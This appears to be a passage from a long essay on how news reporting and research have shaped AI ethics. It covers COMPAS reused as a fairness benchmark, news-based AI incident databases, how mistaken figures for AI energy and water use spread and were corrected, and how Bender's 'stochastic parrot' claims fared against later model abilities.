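By then many researchers were using the data to test their own fairness methods, which ProPublica had not intended. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) examined 558 articles on fairness from seven major conferences and several workshops between 2014 and mid-2021. COMPAS appeared in 81 of them. Only Adult, a set of American census data from 1994, appeared in more, with 118.

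Bao and colleagues explain why researchers keep using the COMPAS data. Researchers submitting conference papers sometimes have less than a week to respond when reviewers ask for another experiment, so they look for free data that record people's race or sex, such as COMPAS. Later researchers use the same data to compare their results with earlier ones, and a paper that leaves them out risks rejection. Each new paper that uses the data therefore makes them harder to avoid, even if nobody thinks they are good.

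The data have several faults as a benchmark besides the one Barenstein found:

- Police and courts influence the outcomes. A person whom a judge keeps in jail has little chance to be arrested again, so the data say little about what that person would have done if released.
- The two-year period is too long for a decision about release before trial, because it includes arrests after the original case has closed.
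- The racial categories are crude. They treat Hispanic as a race, for example, although a person can be both Hispanic and Black.

A method that makes predictions "fairer" on these data may only be fitting them more evenly to a distorted record.

Some authors also misinterpret what the data describe. *It's COMPASlicated* mentions papers that treat a prediction of high risk as the outcome a defendant would want, because "high risk" is the positive label in the file. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) describes the task as predicting whether a "convicted criminal" will reoffend, but these people were awaiting trial and some may have been innocent. *Learning Fairness-aware Relational Structures* (2020) uses the arrest records as "ground truth". It also says that existing work shows COMPAS discriminates against Black defendants, as if the dispute between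 Northpointe and ProPublica over that question were settled.

Bao and colleagues advise researchers not to use criminal justice data as a general-purpose test of fairness methods. They recommend using simulations for general tests and collaborating with criminal justice researchers on any claims about courts. Fabris and colleagues also question whether the most popular datasets are suitable as general benchmarks.

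Researchers can easily accept such warnings in principle and ignore them in practice. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges the concerns of Bao and colleagues but still tests its method on COMPAS, to compare it with an earlier method that used the same data. It does at least state that the results are only a technical comparison and that reliable ground truth does not exist. This choice is defensible for a single paper, but if all researchers make it, COMPAS will remain in use as a benchmark.

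Results on the COMPAS data can also depend heavily on chance. When researchers train their own models on it, two models trained in slightly different ways can have very different error rates for each race. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) combined many models instead of picking one, and the gap in false positive rates shrank to between 1.8 and 3 per cent, far smaller than much of the literature reports. This casts doubt on papers that claim to have found or fixed unfairness in a few models of their own. It does not affect ProPublica's result, which concerns the scores that Northpointe's program gave to real defendants.

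It would be unfair to blame journalism for all this. German Credit, the third most popular dataset in the survey by Fabris and colleagues, did not come from journalists. Researchers often use it to study discrimination by sex, even though existing documentation shows that a person's sex can't be reliably determined from it. The usual problem is that people reuse convenient data without reading about where it came from.

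### Incident databases and risk assessments

COMPAS is an unusually detailed case, but AI ethics also relies on news reports in other ways. The AI Incident Database, the public catalogue that lists the Springer Nature book, takes many of its entries from newspaper articles. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that also draws on the news. Governments and companies can use these collections to decide which risks deserve attention.

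This makes it important to know what the news covers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied English-language articles about AI from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find 12,385 articles that mention harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories. The model's sorting agreed well with their own hand labels on 300 examples. The table shows the percentage of each country's articles that mention three of the categories. "Malicious use" includes cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns.

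| | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

A risk assessment based on South African news would rank economic and social harm well above malicious use, while one based on Israeli news would do the opposite. It is harder to tell from the coverage what each country's own priorities are. Allaham and colleagues write that the United Kingdom regards malicious use as the most important category, but it leads by only 1.2 percentage points in UK news, and newspapers do not necessarily share their readers' priorities.

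The sample is also limited. Allaham and colleagues found 178,172 suitable links but could collect only 31,252 articles, mostly because pages had disappeared or were behind a paywall or a sign-up page. They included only English-language articles, a serious gap for India and South Africa. Their results describe free English-language news better than each country's press as a whole.

Coverage also differed by political leaning. Among American outlets, 36.1 per cent of articles from the right mentioned discrimination or toxic content, against 24.9 per cent from the left, but the outlets were often writing about different things. Right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage programs that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about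 a woman who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her because of a facial recognition error.

A risk assessor who counted all these articles under "discrimination" might conclude that both sides wanted the same thing done. The categories are useful for finding stories, but someone has to read them and decide whether they describe a harm, how serious it is and who suffers it. Outlets on the right supplied only about 6 per cent of the 7,893 American articles, so a few busy newsrooms could have a large effect on the figures for the right.

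### What reporters find and what they miss

Journalists can find things that researchers and companies would not. They know how to obtain public records, talk to the people affected, can protect sources, and do not need a company's permission to publish. Investigative reporters helped to expose the Dutch child benefits scandal, and Allaham and colleagues point out that journalists can uncover harms that companies would rather not report. A single named case can also show a problem that nobody thought to measure, such as facial recognition leading to a wrongful arrest.

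But one arrest, or even 50, cannot show how often this happens. Suppose a database lists 50 wrongful arrests involving facial recognition and ten involving software that reads number plates. Facial recognition may be more dangerous, or police may use it more often, or reporters may find it more interesting. To distinguish between these explanations, we need to know how many times police used each system and what happened when nobody complained. If the number of incidents doubles in a year, the cause may be more harm, more use of AI or more journalists covering the subject.

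Journalists are also more likely to cover harms that happen to identifiable people on a particular day. A program that makes thousands of defendants slightly less likely to get bail may never be reported, because no single defendant can tell that the program made the difference. Reporters also tend to investigate places where they can get documents. ProPublica chose Broward County partly because of Florida's open-records law, so its results may not apply to places that keep their records closed.

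ProPublica avoided the most serious of these problems by requesting the scores of everyone the county had assessed, not only those of people with a grievance. The stories of 50 Black defendants with high scores and no new arrests would have been moving, but the reporters could not have calculated a false positive rate from them. To calculate the 45 per cent rate, they also needed the 990 Black defendants with low scores and no new arrests, whose cases would not have made the news.

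## When research becomes news: figures for energy and water

Researchers reused data that ProPublica had collected, but journalists covering AI's energy and water use have mostly taken their figures from researchers, companies and official documents. Some of the best-known figures are wrong or based on almost no evidence, and critics can use them to accuse researchers of exaggerating the harm AI does. Whether the accusation is fair depends on who made each mistake.

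### Five cars

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, wanted other researchers in natural language processing to know how much energy they were using. They ran several language models on graphics chips for up to a day each and recorded the power the machines drew. Then they multiplied that power by the training times the models' developers had reported, added 58 per cent for cooling and other overheads, and converted the electricity into carbon dioxide using the average emissions rate for American electricity.

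Most of the results were modest. Training the larger version of the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, came to 192 pounds (87 kilograms) of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that includes other greenhouse gases. The exception was a neural architecture search, in which a program tests thousands of model designs to find a better one. Google researchers had used one to improve the Transformer. Strubell and colleagues worked out from Google's paper, without repeating the search, that it would take 274,120 hours on a machine with eight chips. At about 1,515 watts plus overheads, that is 656,347 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of emissions. An average car causes 126,000 pounds over its lifetime, including fuel, so the search was equivalent to about five cars.

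A laboratory runs a search like this once and can then reuse the design many times. Yet people soon treated the estimate as the figure for training a single model, and the researchers were partly responsible. Their table of results put the search under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", in a row labelled "w/ neural architecture search", which specialists would understand but most other people would not. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the researchers then posted the table on Twitter, where it spread widely and attracted the press. Emma Strubell co-wrote both the original study and this account, so it is partly first-hand.

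A 2019 headline in MIT Technology Review said that training "a single AI model" can emit as much carbon as five cars. Further down in the article, the journalist Karen Hao was more careful. She explained that the architecture search had extraordinarily high emissions, and that without it the highest-emitting model produced about 1,400 pounds, close to one passenger's share of a return flight across the United States. Readers who stopped at the headline or the opening paragraphs would not have learned this.

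Researchers also repeated the mistake. In December 2020 someone who develops AI models wrote in The Conversation that, by some estimates, training an AI model produces as much carbon as building and driving five cars. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) gives a worse example, in which Thompson and colleagues mistook the figure for the search for the figure for training. Extrapolating from it, they predicted that a future model would cost $100 billion to train and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month. These researchers could read the original paper as easily as any reporter could, so careless journalism is at most part of the explanation.

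### Google's correction

The people who had run the search could look up what it used. Together with colleagues at Google and Berkeley, they published the result as Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. The search had emitted 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the estimate. Their working shows where the difference came from:

| | Emissions from the search |
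|---|---|
| Estimate by Strubell and colleagues | 284 tonnes |
| Same chips and data centre, but with the small models that Google really used | 15.2 tonnes |
| Google's own chips and data centre | 3.2 tonnes |

The drop from 284 to 15.2 tonnes corrects a factual mistake. To save time and money, the Google researchers had compared designs on small models and enlarged only the most promising ones. Each training step needed 2.3 times less computation because the model was smaller, and 8 times less because it processed fewer examples at once, for a combined factor of 18.7. Strubell and colleagues had mistakenly assumed full-sized models throughout. Google's original paper did mention the small ones, but it made the mistake easy to make because the necessary details were, as Patterson and colleagues concede, "scattered in several subsections".

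The drop from 15.2 to 3.2 tonnes had different causes. Google's chips did more work per watt, and its data centre used less energy for cooling. Strubell and colleagues had said they were assuming widely available chips in an average data centre. They also included a row for Google's chips but left the emissions blank because nobody had published how much power those chips drew.

In the podcast *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models* (Bender and Hanna, 2023), Strubell said that Google had not disclosed its numbers, outsiders had estimated them, and Google was then upset about the estimate. When people at Google asked for comments on a draft of their reply, Strubell asked them to publish the real figures, and has cited those figures since. This is a good answer to the part of the discrepancy that comes from chips and data centres, but a weaker answer to the factor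 of 18.7, because a very careful reader could have found the small models in Google's paper.

The misreading came up on the same podcast. Alex Hanna, one of the hosts, did not have the paper to hand and warned that the summary might be wrong, then said that one training run emitted roughly as much as a car does in its lifetime. Even an admirer of the paper, in conversation with its lead author, remembered it this way, so the simple version is probably easier to remember than the correct one.

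*Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022) puts the carbon emissions from training the improved model, after the search was over, at 2.4 kilograms, about 120,000 times less than 284 tonnes. The comparison is flattering to Google because the 2.4 kilograms exclude emissions that Google offset by buying clean electricity on the same local grid at the same hours. Without that deduction, the figure in the 2021 paper is 14.3 kilograms and the ratio falls to about 20,000, but the headline about training a model was badly wrong on either figure.

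Google's researchers also concluded that the total footprint of training would level off and then shrink within the decade if everyone followed Google's practices. Strubell objected on the podcast that a wrong estimate for one search does not support this. Greater efficiency can even increase total energy use, because people do more of something when it gets cheaper, an effect known as Jevons's paradox.

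As further evidence, Patterson and colleagues measured Google's energy use during one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and found that machine learning accounted for 10 to 15 per cent each time. But Google's total consumption rose from 12.2 terawatt-hours in 2019 to 15.4 in 2020, so a steady share still meant that machine learning used more energy.

### When the headline came true

The five-car claim later became true of many large language models. Patterson and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's training of GPT-3 in 2020 emitted about 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, nearly as much as ten cars. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for training Llama 3.1 in 2024, which Luccioni and colleagues note is 40 times the five-car estimate.

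The comparison needs care because 11,390 tonnes is the total for three models. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, which reproduces Meta's table, lists 8,930 tonnes for the largest model, 2,040 for the middle and 420 for the smallest. Even the smallest is equivalent to about seven cars, and the largest to about 156.

Meta's table also gives a second total of zero for the same training, because Meta bought renewable energy to match its electricity use. The 11,390 tonnes reflect the power grids where the computers were running. A writer can quote a correct figure from the table whether the aim is to alarm readers or reassure them. Meta's figures are estimates that assume every chip ran at its maximum power. In a public forum post, *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint of training*, mrchrisadams asked how Meta had calculated them.

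The large models that came later don't make the 2019 headline correct, because the search it described had emitted about a twentieth of what a car does. New models also don't always emit more than earlier ones. According to ConductAtlas' *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Energy Disclosure*, Meta reported 1,999 tonnes for Llama 4, less than a fifth of the total for Llama 3.1. Training a small language model can emit less than a tonne, so any claim about the emissions from training "an AI model" is bound to mislead unless it specifies which model.

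### Three watt-hours

Many people have read that a question to ChatGPT uses 3 watt-hours of electricity, ten times as much as a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced this claim to two sources, neither of which is a measurement of ChatGPT.

In October 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries estimated in the journal *Joule* that an interaction with a language model uses approximately 3 watt-hours. The estimate combines two sources. The first is a 2009 Google blog post, which put an average search at 0.0003 kilowatt-hours, or 0.3 watt-hours. The second is a 2023 Reuters interview with John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, who said that an exchange with a large language model probably "cost 10 times more" than a standard keyword search. Hennessy was very likely talking about money, since Reuters published the remark in an article about a "billion-dollar search problem".

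De Vries's estimate was a rough guess, based on a remark by Hennessy about cost and made when companies had published very little. It assumes that energy use rises in proportion to cost, although cost also includes the price of the chips. It also assumes that a search in 2023 used as much energy as one in 2009, before Google used language models in search. The estimate was for language models in general, and Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI or with Microsoft, which ran the computers for ChatGPT, but other people repeated the figure as a fact about ChatGPT.

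De Vries got the figure of 3 watt-hours by multiplying the 0.3 watt-hours for a Google search by ten. "3 watt-hours" and "ten times a Google search" therefore can't support each other, though articles often give them together as if they did.

Luccioni and colleagues searched Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption" to see how far the figure had spread, and examined 100 articles published by 11 April 2025. Of these, 53 per cent gave the figure of 3 watt-hours or said that ChatGPT uses ten times as much energy as a search. A further 22 per cent gave another precise number for a query, often as a comparison with households or light bulbs. They conclude that these 75 per cent passed on estimates without mentioning uncertainty or citing a source. Only 5 per cent called for caution or said that nobody outside the companies knew the true figure.

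The search terms probably made the problem look more common than it is in AI coverage generally, since an article about ChatGPT's energy consumption is likely to contain a number. The finding about missing sources is also harder to check than the rest. Luccioni and colleagues say they recorded whether an article used the 3 watt-hour figure, used another figure or urged caution, but they do not mention recording whether it cited a source. Still, anyone could repeat the count of 53, which is hard to explain unless most reporters copied the figure without asking where it came from.

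Not all of them copied it from other reporters. The electricity research institute EPRI used the figure in a 2024 white paper, and it also appeared in *Nature*. A journalist who cites either is repeating a guess, even though they followed the usual advice to rely on respectable sources.

### What the developers report

Since then, two of the largest developers have published figures. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Two months later Google Cloud reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps uses 0.24 watt-hours, the same as watching television for less than nine seconds. The popular figure is about nine times Altman's and more than twelve times Google's.

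These still seem to be the best available figures. In October 2026, Adolf (2026) relied on both in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, along with the research group Epoch AI's independent estimate of about 0.3 watt-hours.

The estimate of 3 watt-hours may be ten times too high now, but it wasn't necessarily too high in 2023. Google's *Our approach to energy innovation and AI’s environmental footprint* says that the energy for a median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 in twelve months. If so, a prompt used about 8 watt-hours at the start of that period (33 × 0.24), and 3 would have been too low. Some models that anyone can download also come close to the old figure. Luccioni and colleagues list tests in which Llama 3 70B used 1.7 watt-hours per query and Command-R Plus used 3.4, counting only the graphics chips. De Vries's guess may have been roughly right for some systems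 when he made it, but reporters kept using it as a fact about ChatGPT long after it was out of date.

The developers' figures need some caution too. Google reports a median, so half of the prompts use more than 0.24 watt-hours, possibly much more. If nine prompts use 0.2 watt-hours each and a tenth prompt, for a long report, uses 20, the median is 0.2 but the average is nearly 2.2. We need the average to work out total energy use. Altman gave an average but did not say how OpenAI calculated it or what it includes. Google's study is more informative. According to ITPro, it counts the AI chips, the computers around them, idle machines kept ready for demand, and the data centre's overheads.

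Neither figure covers everything people now do with AI. *How much energy does AI really use?* (Peters, 2025) mentions an outside estimate for GPT-5 as high as 40 watt-hours per prompt, though OpenAI supplied no data for it. A programmer who leaves an AI agent working for hours may send it only one prompt, so Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* gives separate estimates for chats and for agents' work. The group cannot measure closed models such as ChatGPT directly. Instead, it tests open models that perform similarly and infers figures for the closed ones, much as Strubell and colleagues had to do with Google's search in 2019.

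Water figures have the same problem. United Nations University's *AI’s Environmental Cost, Made Visible* lists Altman's figure of 0.32 millilitres for the average query and notes that the method is undisclosed. It also lists 0.26 millilitres for a Gemini prompt and 50 millilitres for a page of text from the French developer Mistral. A page is longer than many answers, but probably not 190 times longer, so the companies must be counting different things.

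In September 2026, Altman said that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one almond, as Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water*. Darth Sahara (2026) replied on a Russian technology site, in *38 000 запросов ChatGPT равны одному миндалю?*, that nobody can confirm this independently. At the rate Altman gave in 2025, 38,000 queries would use about 12 litres. The new comparison may therefore restate the same undisclosed estimate in a more memorable form, and a reporter should not treat it as a second piece of evidence.

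### A town's water

Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) describes a campaign against a data centre that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, on the edge of Santiago, Chile. Google had told the environmental authorities that the site could use 169 litres of drinking water a second. Hao wrote that this was more than a thousand times the amount used by the whole population of Cerrillos, about 88,000 people.

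Masley (2025), a blogger, noticed in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* that the comparison was impossible. The book's notes gave the town's annual use as 5,097,946 litres. For 88,000 people, that is 0.16 litres per person per day, less than a glass of water for drinking, cooking and washing. Masley suspected that someone had confused litres with cubic metres, which are a thousand times larger.

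That was correct. As Hao (2025) explained in a public correction, the figure came from a government document that said "litros" where it should have said cubic metres. With the right unit, people in Cerrillos use about 159 litres a day each, and the sum is:

169 litres × 31,536,000 seconds in a year = 5,329,584,000 litres

5,329,584,000 ÷ 5,097,946,720 = 1.045

The data centre could therefore use slightly more water than all the homes in the town, not a thousand times more.

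The municipal water service made the original mistake, but Hao had a chance to catch it. In a comment under Masley's post, she wrote that the numbers had seemed strange to her before publication, and that she had asked a Chilean colleague to check the units with the water service. The service never answered. Other journalists and organisations that had followed the dispute then corroborated the numbers, and she published them. They may have confirmed only what the document said, not how much water the town used. Dividing the total by the town's population would have revealed the mistake even without a reply.

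Four fact-checkers worked on the book, and several major newspapers and magazines recommended it. Hao repeated the comparison in an interview with Tech Policy Press. Masley says nobody else pointed out the error in the six months after publication.

The disagreement continued after the unit was corrected. Google could have drawn at most 169 litres a second, and Masley argues that data centres normally use far less than their permits allow. Google's data centres at The Dalles in Oregon had the same permitted maximum and used about 20 per cent of it in a year. Masley therefore estimates that the Chilean site would have used around 1 million gallons (3.8 million litres) a day. That is 1.39 billion litres a year. Masley's post gives 1.77 billion, but this slip hardly affects the conclusion.

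Masley also compares the data centre with the whole municipal water system, which serves about 650,000 people in several districts, instead of with the homes in Cerrillos. Both choices affect the result:

| | Share of household use in Cerrillos | Share of the whole water system |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted maximum | 105% | 10% |
| Masley's estimate, with the slip corrected | 27% | 3% |

Hao kept the maximum for two reasons. Scientists do not agree on how much to deduct for an unbuilt data centre, so any deduction would be speculation, and companies can ask for more water later. In Aragon, Spain, Amazon asked to raise the limit for three existing data centres by 48 per cent because it expected hotter weather.

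Hao is right that one site in Oregon is weak evidence for a forecast about Chile, and in her corrected sentence she claims only that the data centre "could" use this much. But many readers will take the figure as a prediction unless they know it is an upper limit. It would have been more informative to say that the permit exceeded the town's household use and that a similar Google site had used about a fifth of its permit. Amazon's request shows that a limit can rise, but not how much of it a typical data centre uses.

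Masley overstates Hao's error by putting it at a factor of 4,500. Only a factor of 1,000 is clearly a mistake, caused by using the wrong unit. The remaining factor of about 4.5 comes from replacing the permitted maximum with Masley's own estimate, which is a disputed judgement.

Hao also corrected a global estimate. Citing researchers at the University of California, Riverside, the book had said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. Their figure was for withdrawal, which is all the water taken from rivers and other sources. Much of it cools power stations and then flows back. Consumption covers only the water that does not return, and the researchers put it at 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, about a tenth of the withdrawal. According to Masley, that figure was in the next sentence of their study. This mistake was Hao's own and did not involve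 the water service. Hao changed "consume" to "use" and explained that the total includes the water needed to generate electricity.

### Why the mistakes lasted

In all three cases, a company or public body could have supplied the missing figure. Google could have published the energy its search used, OpenAI could have published the energy used by a query, and the Chilean water service could have answered a question about its units. Developers have become more secretive since these estimates began to circulate. Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable AI models from 2010 to early 2025. The share whose developers directly reported energy or emissions peaked at 10 per cent in 2022. By early 2025, developers of most new models published no information that outsiders could use to estimate these figures. Models without this information handled 84 per cent of the traffic in May 2025 on OpenRouter,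 a service that gives programmers access to many language models.

People guess when data is missing, but they should still say that they are guessing. With one more sentence, a reporter in 2024 could have explained that nobody outside OpenAI knew how much energy a query used, and that one rough estimate was 3 watt-hours.

Poor sourcing can also make AI look better than it is. A popular claim is that AI could cut the world's greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10 per cent by 2030. Luccioni and colleagues traced it to a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group, which based the figure on experience with clients and showed no calculation. The firm repeated it in a later report that Google commissioned. Both researchers and journalists have quoted it as evidence that AI will help the climate, so a guess became a citation in much the same way as the 3 watt-hours figure did.

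Simple checks would have exposed much of this. The table that gave 626,155 pounds for the neural architecture search also gave 192 pounds, one row above, for training a Transformer without it. Anyone who looked up the source of the figure for a Google search would have seen that it was from 2009. These checks take little expertise, but a writer has to doubt a number before checking it, and people seldom doubt one that fits what they already believe. Hao did have doubts about the Cerrillos figure, but she let other people's agreement outweigh them.

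The people involved handled the corrections well. Strubell suggested improvements to the Google paper that corrected the 2019 estimate, and the paper thanks Strubell and calls the faulty estimates "understandable". Hao published the faulty document and the new calculation, and thanked Masley for raising the question. Masley added a note at the top of the original post praising her for this. Many of the faults described in earlier sections met a worse response. For example, researchers went on using bias benchmarks after an audit had found problems in most of their tests.

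Corrections can also be misused. Masley's post ends by calling the whole issue of AI and water "fake", but a few errors in one book cannot prove that. Elsewhere, Masley describes even a 3 per cent increase in demand on the Chilean water system as significant, and Chile was in a severe drought at the time.

Corrections also reach fewer people than the original claims, partly because of whom journalists quote. Luccioni and colleagues read 100 articles in April 2025, and nine still said that training a language model emits as much carbon as five cars, four years after Google had published the real figure for the search.

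## Public commentary on what AI can do

Researchers in AI ethics also tell the public what AI can and cannot do in interviews, podcasts, lectures and popular books, where no reviewer checks their claims first. Critics say the best-known of these researchers badly underestimated the technology. Much of the argument is about the phrase "stochastic parrot", which comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the paper over which Timnit Gebru left Google.

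Listeners to a radio interview believe a researcher partly because of the research, although the interview has no room for a method section. The researcher therefore owes it to them to make clear whether a statement is a finding, a forecast or a recommendation. If a forecast fails, the researcher should correct it publicly, because the interview stays online and people go on quoting it.

Bender and Koller (2020) argued similarly in *Climbing towards NLU* that researchers working on language and computers should make only claims that their methods support. They objected to papers and company blog posts that credited BERT, a Google language model, with "understanding" sentences or the intent behind a search, and they blamed such wording for hype in the press. Their standard is reasonable, and it applies equally to claims that a machine can't do something.

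### Four claims in one paper

A language model, as Bender and colleagues define it, is a system trained to predict text, for example the next word from the words before it. They make four main claims about large ones:

- The models pick up biases from their training text.
- Building ever larger models costs a great deal of energy and money.
- The models produce text without any reference to meaning.
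- Their text misleads readers, who assume that somebody means it.

The claim about bias is mostly empirical. Bender and colleagues point out that OpenAI collected the training text for its model GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where 67 per cent of American users in 2016 were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. Another training set leaves out every page that contains any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex, which probably removes many pages written by and for gay people. These facts are about the text, so finding out what a model learned from it requires testing the model. Calling the result harmful also requires a moral premise.

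The claim about costs is also empirical, although the figures have caused separate problems. One could object that a list of costs means little without the benefits. Bender and colleagues write far more about harms, but they do consider one benefit, better automatic captions for deaf people. They ask whether developers could keep language models for that purpose while marking machine-written text so that people can detect it.

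Experimental evidence suggests that readers are easy to mislead. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, describes a test in which about 80 Americans judged whether people or GPT-3 had written short news articles. They were right 52 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, compared with 86 per cent when the model was a deliberately bad one. Readers often couldn't tell who had written a text, but the test didn't measure whether they believed it. Bender and colleagues describe a case with worse consequences, in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew.

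The claim about meaning is harder to test, because people first have to agree on what meaning is.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller define meaning as the link between an expression and the speaker's communicative intent, which is what the speaker wants to get across. The intent behind "Open the window!", for example, is to get somebody to open the window. Understanding someone means working out the intent from the expression. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it is given, because intents concern things outside language and the training text contains only expressions.

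They illustrate this with a story. Two people, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies so well that it can cut the cable and take B's place. Small talk goes smoothly. Then A invents a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus has never connected the word "coconut" with a coconut, so it can only send something vague and encouraging. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon, and the octopus can't help.

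Bender and Koller tried the bear on GPT-2. One of its suggestions was to strap the sticks to your chest and run away.

The story is meant to show that the octopus does not understand the messages and will therefore fail at certain tasks. Whether it understands them depends on the theory of meaning. Some philosophers and linguists think a word's meaning consists at least partly in how people use it, and on that view the octopus may have learned much of it. Whether it will fail at those tasks is an empirical question that does not depend on a theory of meaning.

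Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, calls the reasoning about meaning circular. If meaning by definition requires something outside language, and the training data contain only language, the conclusion follows trivially. This criticism goes a little too far. People can learn a lot about places they have never visited by reading, so how much a system could work out from text alone is a real question. Bender and Koller also say it would count against their conclusion if translation software that learns from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translations to study, became as accurate as software that learns from translations.

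But they add that one could then conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If they can say this about every task that a language model masters, no evidence could count against their claim, and it couldn't be used to predict what language models will be unable to do.

### "Three plus five equals"

Bender and Koller made one prediction that is easy to check. In December 2019 they had GPT-2 complete the sentence "Three plus five equals" five times. Four of the completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other was a piece of fiction with no number in it. They concluded that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM". They use "pure LM" to mean a system that has learned only by predicting text.

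This prediction was wrong, and OpenAI had published the evidence by the time the paper was presented at a conference in July 2020. GPT-3, which OpenAI described that May, had also learned only by predicting text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports tests of GPT-3 on 2,000 random problems of each kind. Given some worked examples, it got all the two-digit additions right and 80 per cent of the three-digit ones. Without examples, it still got 77 per cent of the two-digit additions right. The problems used digits instead of the words "three" and "five", but that difference is a weak defence of the prediction.

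The result also casts doubt on part of the reasoning behind the octopus thought experiment. Bender and Koller had argued that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up the deception without learning meaning. OpenAI's researchers searched GPT-3's training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions, in two common formats, and found only 17, so GPT-3 had probably not memorised most of its answers. When it got a sum wrong, it had often failed to carry a 1, a mistake people make when they calculate.

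Bender and Koller ran their test five months before GPT-3 appeared, and they hedged their claim with "we would argue". Language models remained bad at longer sums for a while, and GPT-3 got only 9 per cent of five-digit additions right. In *Investigating the Limitations of the Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) found that a model could not learn five-digit addition when it received the numbers in chunks such as "32". But they also found that accuracy depended strongly on how they wrote the numbers, which suggests that at least part of the difficulty came from the notation rather than from a lack of contact with the world outside language.

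"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (Bender et al., March 2021) would have been a good place to correct the prediction. Its section on understanding relies on the 2020 argument and discusses GPT-3, but doesn't mention that GPT-3 can add.

By late 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. On 2 December Anthropic posted a paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, the decades-old question of whether certain transformations of an infinite-dimensional space always map some smaller part of it into itself. Claude's counterexample shows that they do not always do so, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

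These newer systems are not pure language models because, as Gyges points out, developers also train them on images and use code tests, proof checkers and people's ratings to reward good answers. Bender and Koller allowed for something like this in 2020, when they accepted that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java, a programming language, from code that comes with tests of what each program should do. So the new mathematics does not directly test their claim about pure language models, though GPT-3 had already weakened that claim. It does refute anyone who says in 2026 that AI cannot do difficult intellectual work because it is a stochastic parrot.

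### What Bender says now

In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) disputes the claim that language models reason. Bender argues that people base this claim on scores from limited sets of test questions, and that they may be mistaking the repeated prediction of likely words for reasoning.

This is a good reason to be suspicious of test scores. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers altered the questions so that certain words no longer gave the answers away. It is a weaker objection when a system solves an open problem, because there was no known answer for the system to pick up. Whether a proof is valid also doesn't depend on how the machine found it. Bender wrote the preprint in January 2026, before the proofs of November and December that year, and could still deny that the machine reasoned.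 That dispute would be about what "reasoning" means, and mathematicians can use the proofs either way.

The article also describes translation programs, chess programs, text generators and other kinds of AI as separate systems that are all "purpose-built", a claim that was out of date when Bender wrote it. Some programs are purpose-built, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins. But in 2020 GPT-3 could already do sums, unscramble words, write news articles and answer analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, though nobody had built it specially for any of these tasks. It scored 65 per cent on the analogy questions, while applicants averaged 57 per cent.

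Bender and Alex Hanna make a broader case in *The AI Con*, a 2025 book meant to help readers see through AI hype and resist it. WFMU's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025), the page for a radio interview about the book, links to a report on 25,000 workers that puts the average time saved by AI users at 3 per cent and concludes that AI is nowhere near taking everybody's job. Such a figure is useful for challenging a company that promises to double its customers' output, though a company that exaggerates may still be improving its products quickly. The figure is much less useful for judging what AI can do, because it also reflects which tools people had, how well they used them and how quickly their employers adapted.

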